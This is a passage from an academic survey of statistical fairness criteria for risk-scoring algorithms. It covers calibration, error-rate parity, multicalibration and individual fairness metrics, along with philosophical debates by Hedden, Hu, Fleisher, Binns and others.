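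Passing this test does not prove that fairness requires calibration. Hedden supports the requirement by arguing that if the same score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, it would be evidence of different things depending on who received it, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He thinks fairness may require only a weaker form of calibration, in which a score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group but need not equal that rate.

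Calibration can still conflict with the view that fairness forbids the use of group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all coins in room B a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated method is then to score people by their room. Hedden would sooner give up the ban on using group membership than give up calibration.

### Clear cases and close calls

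The rooms differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B contains close calls. Labels of 0.75 and 0.125 are far from the threshold of 0.5, while 0.6 and 0.4 are near it, so the same method makes twice as many mistakes in room B. Hedden connects this to *infra-marginality*, a problem that Ian Ayres described in 2002 in work on police searches and that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought into the debate on algorithms. On their view, fairness concerns marginal cases, which are those close to the threshold. The least suspicious Black person a tool flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

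Enforcing equal error rates in such a case means applying different standards. To lower the false positive rate in room B from 40% to 30%, the algorithm would have to predict tails for a quarter of the people with a 0.6 coin, even though their coins are identical to those of the people still predicted to get heads. This would also raise room B's false negative rate, already four times room A's, from 40% to 55%.

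Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues give a more serious example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In their model of college admissions, several popular fairness criteria lead to a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. One criterion requires the college to admit all applicants with equal probability, whatever their qualifications. They don't treat calibration as a guarantee of fairness either. In a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel describes it as generally desirable but little assurance that decisions are equitable.

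Unequal error rates can result from infra-marginality rather than unfairness, but how often they do is a separate question. Hedden thinks that real groups with equal base rates probably have at least similar distributions of risk. If so, a large gap in error rates between two such groups would be harder to attribute to infra-marginality than the gap between the rooms in his example.

### Are people like coins?

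Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the group criteria are not necessary for every kind of prediction, but object that Hedden's example uses a kind that is very rare in data science. Hertweck (2023), a co-author, explains the difference in a summary of the paper. Someone can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, without looking at any other coin, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a model has to estimate his risk from what other people did. The criteria might still be necessary for predictions of this second kind.

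This reply also weakens the version of Hedden's argument that doesn't use coins. That version assumes that each person's score equals their true probability, which isn't guaranteed when a model is trained on other people's records. But the reply doesn't show that any criterion is necessary for fairness. As Hertweck says, it leaves the question open for machine learning. Defenders of error-rate parity still have to explain why predictions based on other people's data must produce equal error rates.

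The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more cautious claim, which *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* notes, that an unequal ratio between error rates is possible evidence of unfairness. Whoever sets a threshold trades false positives against false negatives, so if the ratio between the two rates differs across groups, the designer may have weighed the two errors differently for each group. The coin example does not refute this, but it shows how the evidence can mislead, since a single threshold gives a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, also under a single threshold, so the gap does not by itself show that anyone weighed the errors differently.

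David Gray Grant, whom Hu lists among the philosophers defending rejected criteria, argues that a revised form of error-rate parity is a requirement of fair procedure. On his account, an algorithm makes an error when it misjudges whether a person has the quality that qualifies them for a treatment, and that quality need not be a later outcome. In Hedden's rooms, it could be the disposition of a person's coin to favour heads. The algorithm then classifies all 40 people correctly, so its error rates are zero in both rooms. If the quality is instead a settled fact, such as whether a benefit claimant is poor, its true chance is already 0 or 1, so nothing corresponds to a coin labelled 0.75. Hedden's example therefore doesn't refute Grant's criterion on either reading.

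Grant also argues that it matters because social disadvantage tends to produce misleading evidence against people. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure how much legitimate economic opportunity a person has had, so low-risk people from poor areas may look riskier than low-risk people from rich ones. But nobody can observe a defendant's disposition. An auditor has only the recorded outcomes, and the coin example discredits error rates computed from those. Grant accepts that people cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair in his sense.

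### Criteria weaker than calibration

Hedden's list leaves out some criteria that also survive the coins. Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking* in 2022. It requires any difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

(average score in a) − (average score in b) = p(a) − p(b)

Base rate tracking, as Eva (2024) explains in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, allows a tool to treat groups differently only in proportion to relevant differences between them. If women reoffend much less often than men, giving both the same average score would be unfair. Base rate tracking holds in Hedden's example because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room.

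Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that any score that meets the strict form of calibration also meets base rate tracking. The reverse isn't true. In one of their examples, two of three Asian subjects have the outcome and all three score 5/6, while one of three Hispanic subjects has it and all three score 1/2. The average score is 1/6 too high in both groups, so base rate tracking holds but calibration fails. Even base rate tracking conflicts with equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

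Eva also uses a car insurance example to argue that fairness does not require calibration. The example has four groups of equal size and a tool that uses only credit scores.

| | Share who have an accident | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers with a score of 5%, the accident rate is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old drivers, so the tool fails even the weaker form of calibration. At a score of 10%, old drivers have the higher accident rate. Both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%, so Eva concludes that the tool favours neither. Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit pays as much as a riskier young driver, and it is little comfort to her that old drivers with bad credit pay too little for their risk.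 Young drivers have a complaint too, since the tool sorts them by a feature that predicts nothing about their driving. Hu's objection is convincing, because insurance customers pay their own premiums and a bargain for someone else of the same age doesn't compensate them.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a still weaker criterion, *spanning*, which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores of its members. If 25% of a group reoffend but every member scores above 0.25, the tool overstates the risk of the group as a whole. Calibration implies spanning, so the coins pass this test too. Unlike base rate tracking, spanning can hold together with error-rate parity when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. But it rules out very little, and Nielsen and Stewart do not suggest that meeting it is enough to make a tool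 fair.

### The hiring committee

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that fairness does not require calibration either. He imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past sexism kept women from getting the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The hiring committee judges each application without regard to gender. It recognises 90% of qualified applicants and turns away 90% of unqualified ones.

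| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| of whom approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified | 320 | 480 |
| of whom approved | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such a test, and most people would call it unbiased. Yet its approval is much stronger evidence of qualification for a man than for a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that if this disparity is not unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it would be unfair in sentencing. He considers several possible differences between the two cases, such as that a court harms people whereas an employer benefits them, or that a court belongs to the state, and finds none convincing. He admits that this part of his case relies on placing the burden of proof on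 those who see a difference.

In the terms used here, the committee violates predictive parity, which Hedden also rejects. But the example can easily be adapted into an objection to calibration. Suppose the committee gave a score of 0.69 to everyone it approved, because 180 of the 260 approved applicants are qualified. To calibrate the scores by gender, it would have to raise them to 0.84 for men and cut them to 0.27 for women with equally good applications. Hedden faced the same conflict between calibration and blindness to group membership with the unlabelled coins, and he chose calibration. That choice is easy to accept when the groups are rooms, but much harder when a woman would lose a job because past sexism held back other women.

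Robert Long defends calibration and argues against error-rate parity. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that if Long's argument works, it also works against calibration, at least where the miscalibration is due to different base rates. Long considers a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. Had he been white with the same answers and the same record, he would have received the same score, so the higher false positive rate among Black defendants gives him no reason to wish that he belonged to the other group. Long infers that he has no complaint about the procedure. Lippert-Rasmussen applies the same reasoning to an unqualified man whom the committee rejects. As a woman he would have had the same 10% chance of being approved by mistake, so he has no complaint about approval being weaker evidence for women.

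### What does a score of 8 mean?

Hu disputes the reason that Hedden, Long and many computer scientists give for valuing calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people from different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a tool can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu leaves open whether calibration might be valuable for some other reason.

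She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. Each percentage is the share of a group that has the target outcome.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

A score of 8 corresponds to 80% for both Black and white people, for both 20- and 35-year-olds, and for every combination of race and age, so the tool is calibrated for all these groups. It is not calibrated by sex, since an 8 corresponds to 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

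Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. According to the table, her chance of the outcome is 80% if she is considered as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, 65% as a white woman (both ages combined), and 70% as a white woman of 20. A judge who knows that the tool is calibrated by race has no reason to choose 80% over the other figures.

Probability theorists call this the *reference class problem*. Assigning a probability to a single case means placing it in some class of cases, and different classes give different probabilities. John Venn discussed the problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it in the twentieth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from insurance. An insurer who asks only for a client's age will calculate the risk for people born in the same year. If the client is a man, he also belongs to the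 class of men, whose risk is different.

The narrowest class with reliable figures is a natural choice, but it depends on what the court knows. For Emily it would be white women of 20, so her chance would be 70%. If the court then learned that she has a disability or a steady job, she would fall into a narrower class with another figure. Narrower classes also contain fewer people, so their figures are less reliable. Hu cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who thinks a general theory of the right reference class is unlikely to be found.

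*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no problem to solve, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of people and one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about. This is sensible advice for someone buying a forecasting tool, but following it means accepting much of Hu's position. If the choice of sets depends on what the user cares about, someone has to justify choosing race over sex, and calibration by race does not justify that choice.

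Hu also argues that to know that calibration by race gives scores the right meaning, one must already know that race is the right reference class for everybody. But someone with a general method for finding the right class could look up each person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration. This goes a little too far. A regulator with good data might work out the right classes and use them to test a tool, while the judges who read the scores lacked the data and time to do so. Calibration on those classes would then give the judges useful assurance. Hu's main point still holds, because calibration by race alone doesn't give them that assurance.

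She also suggests that the problem went unnoticed for so long because the people in philosophers' examples usually have only one or two features, such as which room they are in. That leaves hardly any choice of reference class. Hedden's coin example leaves none, because the label gives the true chance. Eva's criterion has the same problem, since similar base rates in two loan applicants' racial groups justify similar scores for them only if race is the right reference class for each.

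### Calibration for every group

One response is to require calibration for every group to which a person belongs, but only a perfect predictor can meet that requirement. Among people with a score of 0.8, those who turn out not to have the target outcome form a group with an outcome rate of 0%, so the score is wrong for that group. Nielsen and Stewart prove the general result with even simpler groups, of one person each. Emily either will or will not have the outcome, so for the group containing only Emily, every score except 0 or 1 is wrong. Base rate tracking and spanning also require a perfect predictor if they have to hold for every group.

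Nielsen and Stewart give two reasons to worry about even such artificial groups: a race or a sex may also have only one member in a small population, and bias can matter in groups that nobody thought to list. A tool's bias against people from rural areas, for example, would be worth correcting even if "rural" was not on anyone's list.

An imperfect tool can meet the milder demand of calibration for every group that the recorded features can define. In Hu's example, the tool could score each of the eight groups at its own outcome rate, so that Emily scored 0.7 and a white man of 20 scored 0.9. It would then be calibrated by race, age, sex and every combination of them, but still wrong about many individuals. In the general case, described in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), the only predictor calibrated down to the individual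 is the "Bayes optimal" one, which gives each combination of features its true outcome rate. So Hu's claim that only perfect predictors are calibrated for all groups is correct if "all" includes groups defined by their outcomes, but too strong if it covers only groups that the recorded features can define.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small margin of error, for every group in a collection chosen by the designer. The groups may overlap. A tool that gives everyone in a group the group's base rate is calibrated for that group. But if the group contains a subgroup that anyone could have recognised beforehand as having a much higher rate, the tool treats clearly different people alike. Adding that subgroup to the collection forces the tool to score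 them differently. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) points out that a rich collection goes well beyond the usual protected groups and so guards against a kind of algorithmic stereotyping.

The method has two main limits. The tool can still be miscalibrated for groups outside the collection, as *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes, and a large collection requires a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations, most of which would contain few people or none. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, such methods typically need at least tens of thousands of cases to give statistical guarantees. The study favours a test that looks for miscalibration in all subgroups that appear in the audit data, without a predefined collection, though this test too can find only groups that the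 data describe.

Hu accepts that multicalibration improves predictions but says it makes progress only insofar as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. That is true, but the progress can be considerable. Under the original tool, Emily's score of 8 could mean anything from 65% to 80%. If every group has its own score, every class in the table gives 70% for people with her score. It remains uncertain how facts outside the table, such as her job or health, would change the figure.

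### Does calibration protect groups?

A defender of calibration can accept all this and reply that calibration by sex guarantees only that a score of 8 corresponds to the same average risk among women as among men, which doesn't guarantee anything about Emily. Hu finds this guarantee weak because tools score individual women, and there is no separate "woman score" for women as a group. The average woman is a statistical fiction, and a real woman with a misleading score gains little from hearing that scores are accurate for women on average.

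Her reply underrates how useful group averages are for judging a policy. Suppose a court detains everyone with a score of 8 under the tool in her table. Among 1,000 women with that score, 325 would not have had the target outcome, compared with 75 among 1,000 men. A woman can object to a rule that detains women at a much lower average risk than men, even if nobody can say what her own probability is. A legislature deciding whether to approve the tool can only compare its effects on large numbers of people, and it needs the averages to do that. Hu acknowledges in a footnote that her argument may not persuade people who already care about fairness to groups.

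Hu is right, however, that a good average can hide the people who are worst off. The tool in her table is calibrated for 20-year-old Black people, but the men in that group have a rate of 100% and the women 60%. An auditor who checked only race and age would miss that the tool overstates the women's risk. Hu connects this with work on intersectionality, which holds that analyses focused on a group's typical member tend to neglect its most marginalised members.

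Hedden's position lies between the two, because he is concerned with unfairness to an individual *because of* a group. Hu's criticism is more damaging here. Suppose that women's scores overstate their risk. The reason may be that the training data contained few women, that the tool ignores a feature more common among women, or that it uses sex directly. Calibration figures look the same in all three cases, so they cannot establish that a woman received a bad score because she is a woman. Hedden explains "because of" in terms of causes, so by his own standard, establishing this would require examining how the tool works. Miscalibration is then a reason to investigate, and Hedden allows at most the same role for violations of the ten criteria he rejects.

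### If no criterion is necessary

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that the procedural fairness of a computation depends on a single formal criterion. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, think calibration may be required in one case and not in another, so an argument from one example does not carry over to the next. The examples here favour their view. Unequal error rates between Hedden's rooms are harmless, and calibration by gender would do harm in the hiring case. We can infer little from either example about a court that uses risk scores to decide whom to detain.

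A statistical criterion that isn't a requirement of fairness can still help detect unfairness. Fair algorithms sometimes violate error-rate parity, but unfair ones may violate it much more often. Hedden accepts that a violation can be some evidence of unfairness, for example that an algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. Fleisher develops this approach in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. The strength of the evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and close cases each group contains. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point about calibration in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). If people stereotype minority men as dangerous, and minority men reoffend less often than others with the same score, the miscalibration may well be a sign of that prejudice.

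In Hedden's rooms, anyone worried about the unequal false positive rates can read the labels and see that nothing is wrong. Defendants have no such labels, so a court that finds unequal rates has to look for the cause in the tool's inputs, the arrest records or the mix of clear and close cases. Until it has done so, it cannot rule out unfairness.

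## Does treating similar people similarly avoid the problem?

Group averages reveal little about how a system treated any one member. *Individual fairness* requires a model to give similar predictions to any two people who are similar for the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) after finding cases in which a decision-maker satisfies statistical parity but still treats individuals in a way they call "blatantly unfair".

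Statistical parity fixes how many people a decision-maker selects from each group but not which ones. An employer who does not want to hire from a minority can therefore interview the right number of its members but deliberately pick unqualified ones. Qualified minority applicants lose their chance, and the employer can later use the poor interviews as an excuse to reject the whole group. Ignorance can have a similar effect. Suppose the most talented minority students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A recruiter who looks for finance graduates in both groups can hire equal shares and still pass over the best minority candidates. To avoid this, the recruiter has to know who belongs to which group.

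### The distance between two people

Dwork and colleagues start from a *metric*, d(x, y), a number that states how different persons x and y are for a particular task. The model M gives each person a set of chances, such as a 70% chance of admission and a 30% chance of rejection. D measures how far apart two people's chances are. The model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

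If there are only two outcomes, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of admission.

Suppose a college sets d equal to the gap in test scores divided by 1,000. Applicants with 1600 and 1500 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of admission may differ by at most 0.1. If one has a 90% chance and the other a 70% chance, this pair alone proves that the college has broken the rule. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any individual notion of fairness should likewise compare people, and that every violation should be provable with finite evidence.

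Applied strictly, the rule forbids any sharp cut-off. A college that admits only applicants with at least 1500 gives someone with 1490 no chance and someone with 1500 a certain place, although the rule lets their chances differ by at most 0.01. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites a similar objection, that the legal maxim "treat like cases alike" would forbid a minimum driving age if applied strictly. Dwork and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the decision-maker use a lottery. The college could set each applicant's chance at (score − 600)/1,000, which gives 90% at 1500 and 89% at 1490. But someone with 1500 who lost this lottery might not accept that a person with 1100 had won it.

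Many rules treat similar people similarly under a given metric, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose whichever rule best serves its aims. With the same metric for creditworthiness, for instance, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another may target people with bad credit. The metric limits how differently each advertiser treats similar people but does not determine whom it favours.

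Now suppose the college adds 100 points to the scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group before it measures distances. An applicant from that group with 1500 is then at distance zero from an applicant from the other group with 1600, so the two must have the same chance. The inequality hasn't changed, but a difference in chances that used to satisfy it now violates it, so the moral decision lies in the choice of metric. Dwork and colleagues recognise this, and mention that some admissions offices already add points in this way. They want metrics to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose them or a civil rights organisation would propose them.

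### What it guarantees for groups

Individual fairness sometimes produces statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under individual fairness, the selection rates of two groups can differ by no more than the *earthmover distance* between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. If one group's scores follow the same distribution as the other's but are 100 points lower, the distance is 0.1, and the admission rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. The lottery above reaches that limit if all scores lie between 600 and 1600. Once the college adds 100 points to the lower scores, the two distributions are identical, so the admission rates must be equal. Individual fairness and statistical parity are therefore compatible if the groups have similar features, as *Alternative Fairness and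 Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) also notes.

Treating similar people similarly protects groups much less when they are far apart. Dwork and colleagues describe a population that, scaled to 1,000 people, has 100 minority and 900 majority members. The metric sorts them by credit score, and the low-credit set contains 90 people from each group, all very far from everyone outside the set. A lender who wants to lose minority customers can send the whole low-credit set a hostile message. This drives away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, yet the lender has treated similar people alike. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups.

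### Where would the metric come from?

Someone has to put a number on how different two people are, and this is hard even in simple cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. It is not obvious how different they are, or whether either is more similar to a third applicant. Comparing recorded features directly can mislead. A young, obese person and an old, fit person differ in most respects but may have a similar risk of stroke, as *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out. Researchers sometimes use a convenient formula anyway. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses straight-line distance between applicants' features "for simplicity", while acknowledging that choosing a measure requires deep knowledge of the case.

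Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, say that the lack of a metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness. Their remedy is to ask experts questions like "Is this X-ray more similar to that one or to the other?", which people find easier to answer than "How similar are these two?" They assume that the true distance has the form

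d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀK(x − y)

where x and y are lists of features and the matrix K contains the weight of each feature and combination of features. Experts may make mistakes, but they make fewer when the answer is clear. If the two squared distances are 1 and 3, for example, an expert picks the nearer X-ray with probability e³/(e¹ + e³), or about 88%. The algorithm looks for the K that makes the experts' answers most likely, and Olson and colleagues prove that it approaches the true K as the number of people in the data grows.

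Other methods need less than a full similarity metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, but it guarantees similar treatment for similar subpopulations rather than for every pair of individuals. *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* drops the metric and has a panel, or particular individuals, judge pairs of people directly. It tests this approach on the COMPAS data. Binns also describes methods that learn similarity from the data without a panel, such as by clustering people. These take less work, but people with similar records don't necessarily deserve similar treatment.

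### Fleisher's objections

Relying on experts is risky because they may share a bias. Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are random, which is the case Olson and colleagues model. But if most of them underrate applicants from a particular kind of school, asking more would give a more precise estimate of a biased metric. Fleisher therefore recommends checking any learned metric against group criteria, which can reveal biases that show up only in the aggregate.

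Even unbiased experts need to know which similarities are relevant. Fleisher compares two universities that both want successful students. One uses a model trained on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success accurately, partly because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university treats similar people similarly under some metric. Race affects the distances in both metrics, and the idea of similarity doesn't explain why one use of race is worse. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because whoever builds the metric must already know what is fair. He allows that it may be useful for combining judgements about fairness that people have already made. Dwork and colleagues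 could accept that role, since they expected the metric to come from outside.

Treating people alike is not enough either. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects every applicant. The college treats all applicants the same, but those who could have succeeded can still complain. They have a claim of *non-comparative justice*, which concerns what a person is due regardless of what others receive. Statistical parity shares this weakness with individual fairness, since the college satisfies both. In another of his examples, a developer raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Unlike individual fairness, calibration rules this out, because the inflated scores no longer match the outcome rates.

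Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both scored 1300 on the test. Claire retakes it and scores 1320. The committee clearly prefers Claire with the higher score, but it still cannot decide between her and Bridget. Fleisher treats indecision as equal distance from an ideal applicant, so Bridget must be exactly as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as she is after it. No set of distances can satisfy this, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal.

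The argument works against a metric that also ranks people, but individual fairness only needs a metric that measures how similar they are. A college could place the two Claires 0.02 apart and each of them 0.05 from Bridget, which would limit how much their chances may differ without ranking them. The committee would still have to justify setting the distance to Bridget at 0.05 rather than 0.3, and it is hard to see how it could if charity work and science prizes really have no common measure.

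Fleisher wants to keep the method. He thinks clear cases of similar people being treated differently are evidence of unfairness and that developers should use individual and group measures together.

### Are individual and group fairness in conflict?

Combining statistical criteria for groups with a rule that similar people be treated similarly seems to cause problems. Binns imagines an employer who corrects a model that favours men. A man who misses out on an interview then points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Researchers often describe this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still treats the two as competing goals, although *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) suggests that they can be complementary.

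Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not rest on conflicting principles. People associate individual fairness with consistency and group fairness with equality, but either kind of measure can serve either value. A college that cares about equality can build it into the similarity metric, for instance by treating an exam score as more impressive if the applicant took the exam in a second language. Individual fairness is also no closer to judging each case on its own merits, because it still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. He thinks the important question is why the groups differ, and he pairs each of two answers with one individual measure and one group measure.

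| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance based on unadjusted features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

His lending example covers both rows. A bank finds that men in its records have repaid loans more often than women. It investigates and learns that clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it decides that these causes are unjust and account for the gap, it can either reweight its data to bring approval rates closer together or adjust the women's late payments and expenses before measuring how similar two applicants are. Either way, a man may lose a loan to a woman with a worse record on paper. If the bank instead finds that the gap is due to choices borrowers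 are responsible for, it can compare the records as they are or require calibration.

On this account, the usual conflict is between measures from different rows. Unadjusted distance conflicts with statistical parity because they make opposite assumptions about the cause. Adjusted distance conflicts with calibration for the same reason, but in this case the individual measure is the one that favours the disadvantaged group.

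Binns links the two rows to a framework from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). It distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a questionnaire score. Because nobody can observe the real qualities, a designer has to assume something about them. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements accurately reflect real differences between people. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have essentially the same real qualities, so any gap in the measurements comes from bias. Friedler and colleagues show that comparing individuals by their measurements guarantees fairness under the first assumption, and that equal treatment of groups guarantees non-discrimination under the second. Binns adds that comparing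 individuals can also suit "we're all equal" if the designer adjusts the distances between them to undo the bias.

### Does the conflict vanish or move?

Much of the problem moves into the assumptions about who counts as similar, as Binns acknowledges. This is still useful because it makes those assumptions open to challenge. If the employer believes that women had to overcome more obstacles to get the same qualifications, the rejected man cannot answer just by repeating that his are as good. He has to dispute the claim about obstacles, which evidence can support or weaken. But the argument works only for people who accept an adjusted metric as a form of individual fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* defines similarity by non-sensitive features, which rules out adding points for group membership.

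Some conflict also remains inside each row. Suppose 90% of men and 80% of women with a clean repayment record repay their next loan, and the difference is due entirely to choices the bank has no record of. Under unadjusted distance, a man and a woman with clean records count as identical and must get the same score, but calibration requires 0.9 for the man and 0.8 for the woman. Both measures belong to the row for personal choices, so agreeing on the cause is not enough to choose between them. In the other row, adding 100 points to every score in a group produces parity only if the group's whole distribution is 100 points too low.

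Nor do researchers agree on which measure goes with which assumption. Binns associates equal false positive rates with structural bias. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, instead pair error-rate parity with "what you see is what you get". They want to avoid *disparity amplification*, which occurs when a model's outputs differ more between groups than the real qualities do. If both error rates are equal across groups a and b, the difference in the share flagged is

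(p(a) − p(b)) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

which cannot be larger than the difference in base rates. If the records are accurate, error-rate parity therefore prevents amplification. Calibration does not. Suppose everyone in group a has a calibrated score of 0.6 and everyone in group b a calibrated score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 flags all of a and none of b, which turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100. A bank that trusts its records thus has a reason to prefer error-rate parity to the measure in Binns's table.

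A further problem is that Binns treats his two assumptions as equivalent to those of Friedler and colleagues, but an accurate record can have an unjust cause. In the lending example, lenient clerks distort the record, because a man's late payment may not count as late. Single parenthood can also make it harder to repay on time, so the record may be correct even if society has treated these women unfairly. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) calls the distortion "measurement bias" and the social injustice "life's bias". Correcting for the clerks' leniency should improve the bank's predictions. Ignoring the effect of single parenthood would make them worse, and some women could end up with loans they cannot repay. The paper argues that unjust life's bias does not always justify statistical parity. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on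 which groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. Binns's equivalence depends on that reading, which is a moral commitment that better data could not confirm.

Most real disparities probably have mixed causes, but Binns works through only the two ends of what he calls a spectrum. Yeom and Tschantz think neither extreme assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a range of intermediate assumptions, with a parameter for how biased the data are against a group and a corresponding fairness test. Friedler and colleagues note that bias can widen a gap that was already real. Equalising the groups completely would then discriminate against the better-qualified group.

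The adjusted metric handles mixed causes better than statistical parity does. Suppose 60 points of a 100-point gap come from worse schools and 40 from choices. The college can add 60 points to the scores of the disadvantaged group, so that an applicant with 1500 counts as having 1560. Her chance of admission may then be at most 0.04 below that of an applicant from the other group with 1600, whereas statistical parity would close the whole gap. But the college needs a way to determine the 60 points, and people who disagree about how far poor schooling excuses a low score will disagree about that number too.

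Even a correct figure would be an average. A rich applicant from the disadvantaged group who went to an excellent school would get the 60 points, and a poor applicant from the other group who went to a bad school would get none. Basing the adjustment on the school instead would come closer to what each applicant faced, though everyone from the same school would still get the same number of points.

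## Is it unfair to judge a person by what similar people did?

Even a college that carefully adjusts its applicants' scores judges each of them partly by how others from the same school turned out. *Individual justice* is the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Taken literally, this would make nearly every decision about another person unjust, though many people find the idea obvious. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower right that they can defend.

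### Aristotle's other maxim

Individual fairness echoes Aristotle's maxim that justice treats like cases alike. In his paper on individual and group fairness, Binns pairs this maxim with Aristotle's remark that one cannot "pronounce rightly in general terms" about some things, including "the raw material of human behaviour". German lawyers call the corresponding ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or "justice in the particular case", and Frederick Schauer calls it "individualised" or "particularised" justice.

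Predictive models generalise by design. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen sets out the reasoning in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021). If a person has features G, and a share x of the other people with G had outcome F, then one should be about x confident that this person will have F too. Only the premise that the person has G is about that person. The method is older than computers. A tool developed in 1933 for parole decisions in Chicago sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history and conduct in prison, and gave the board the rearrest rate among past members of each group.

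Binns points out that an individually fair model also fails the test of individual justice. Suppose two benefit claimants have each reported a change of income late twice. One was hiding a job, and the other was looking after a dying parent. If the records contain only the number of late reports, any similarity metric puts the two at distance zero, and both get the same score, based on what earlier claimants with two late reports did. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of group generalisation, with very small groups. Individual justice would require the official to set aside lessons from earlier cases and consider facts and reasons that nobody had listed in advance, which a model with fixed inputs cannot do.

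He concludes that if the reason for adopting individual fairness is to treat people as individuals, perhaps we should reconsider whether to use machine learning in such settings at all. He does not claim that individual justice matters most in every setting, and he calls it deeply impractical for anyone who wants to automate decisions.

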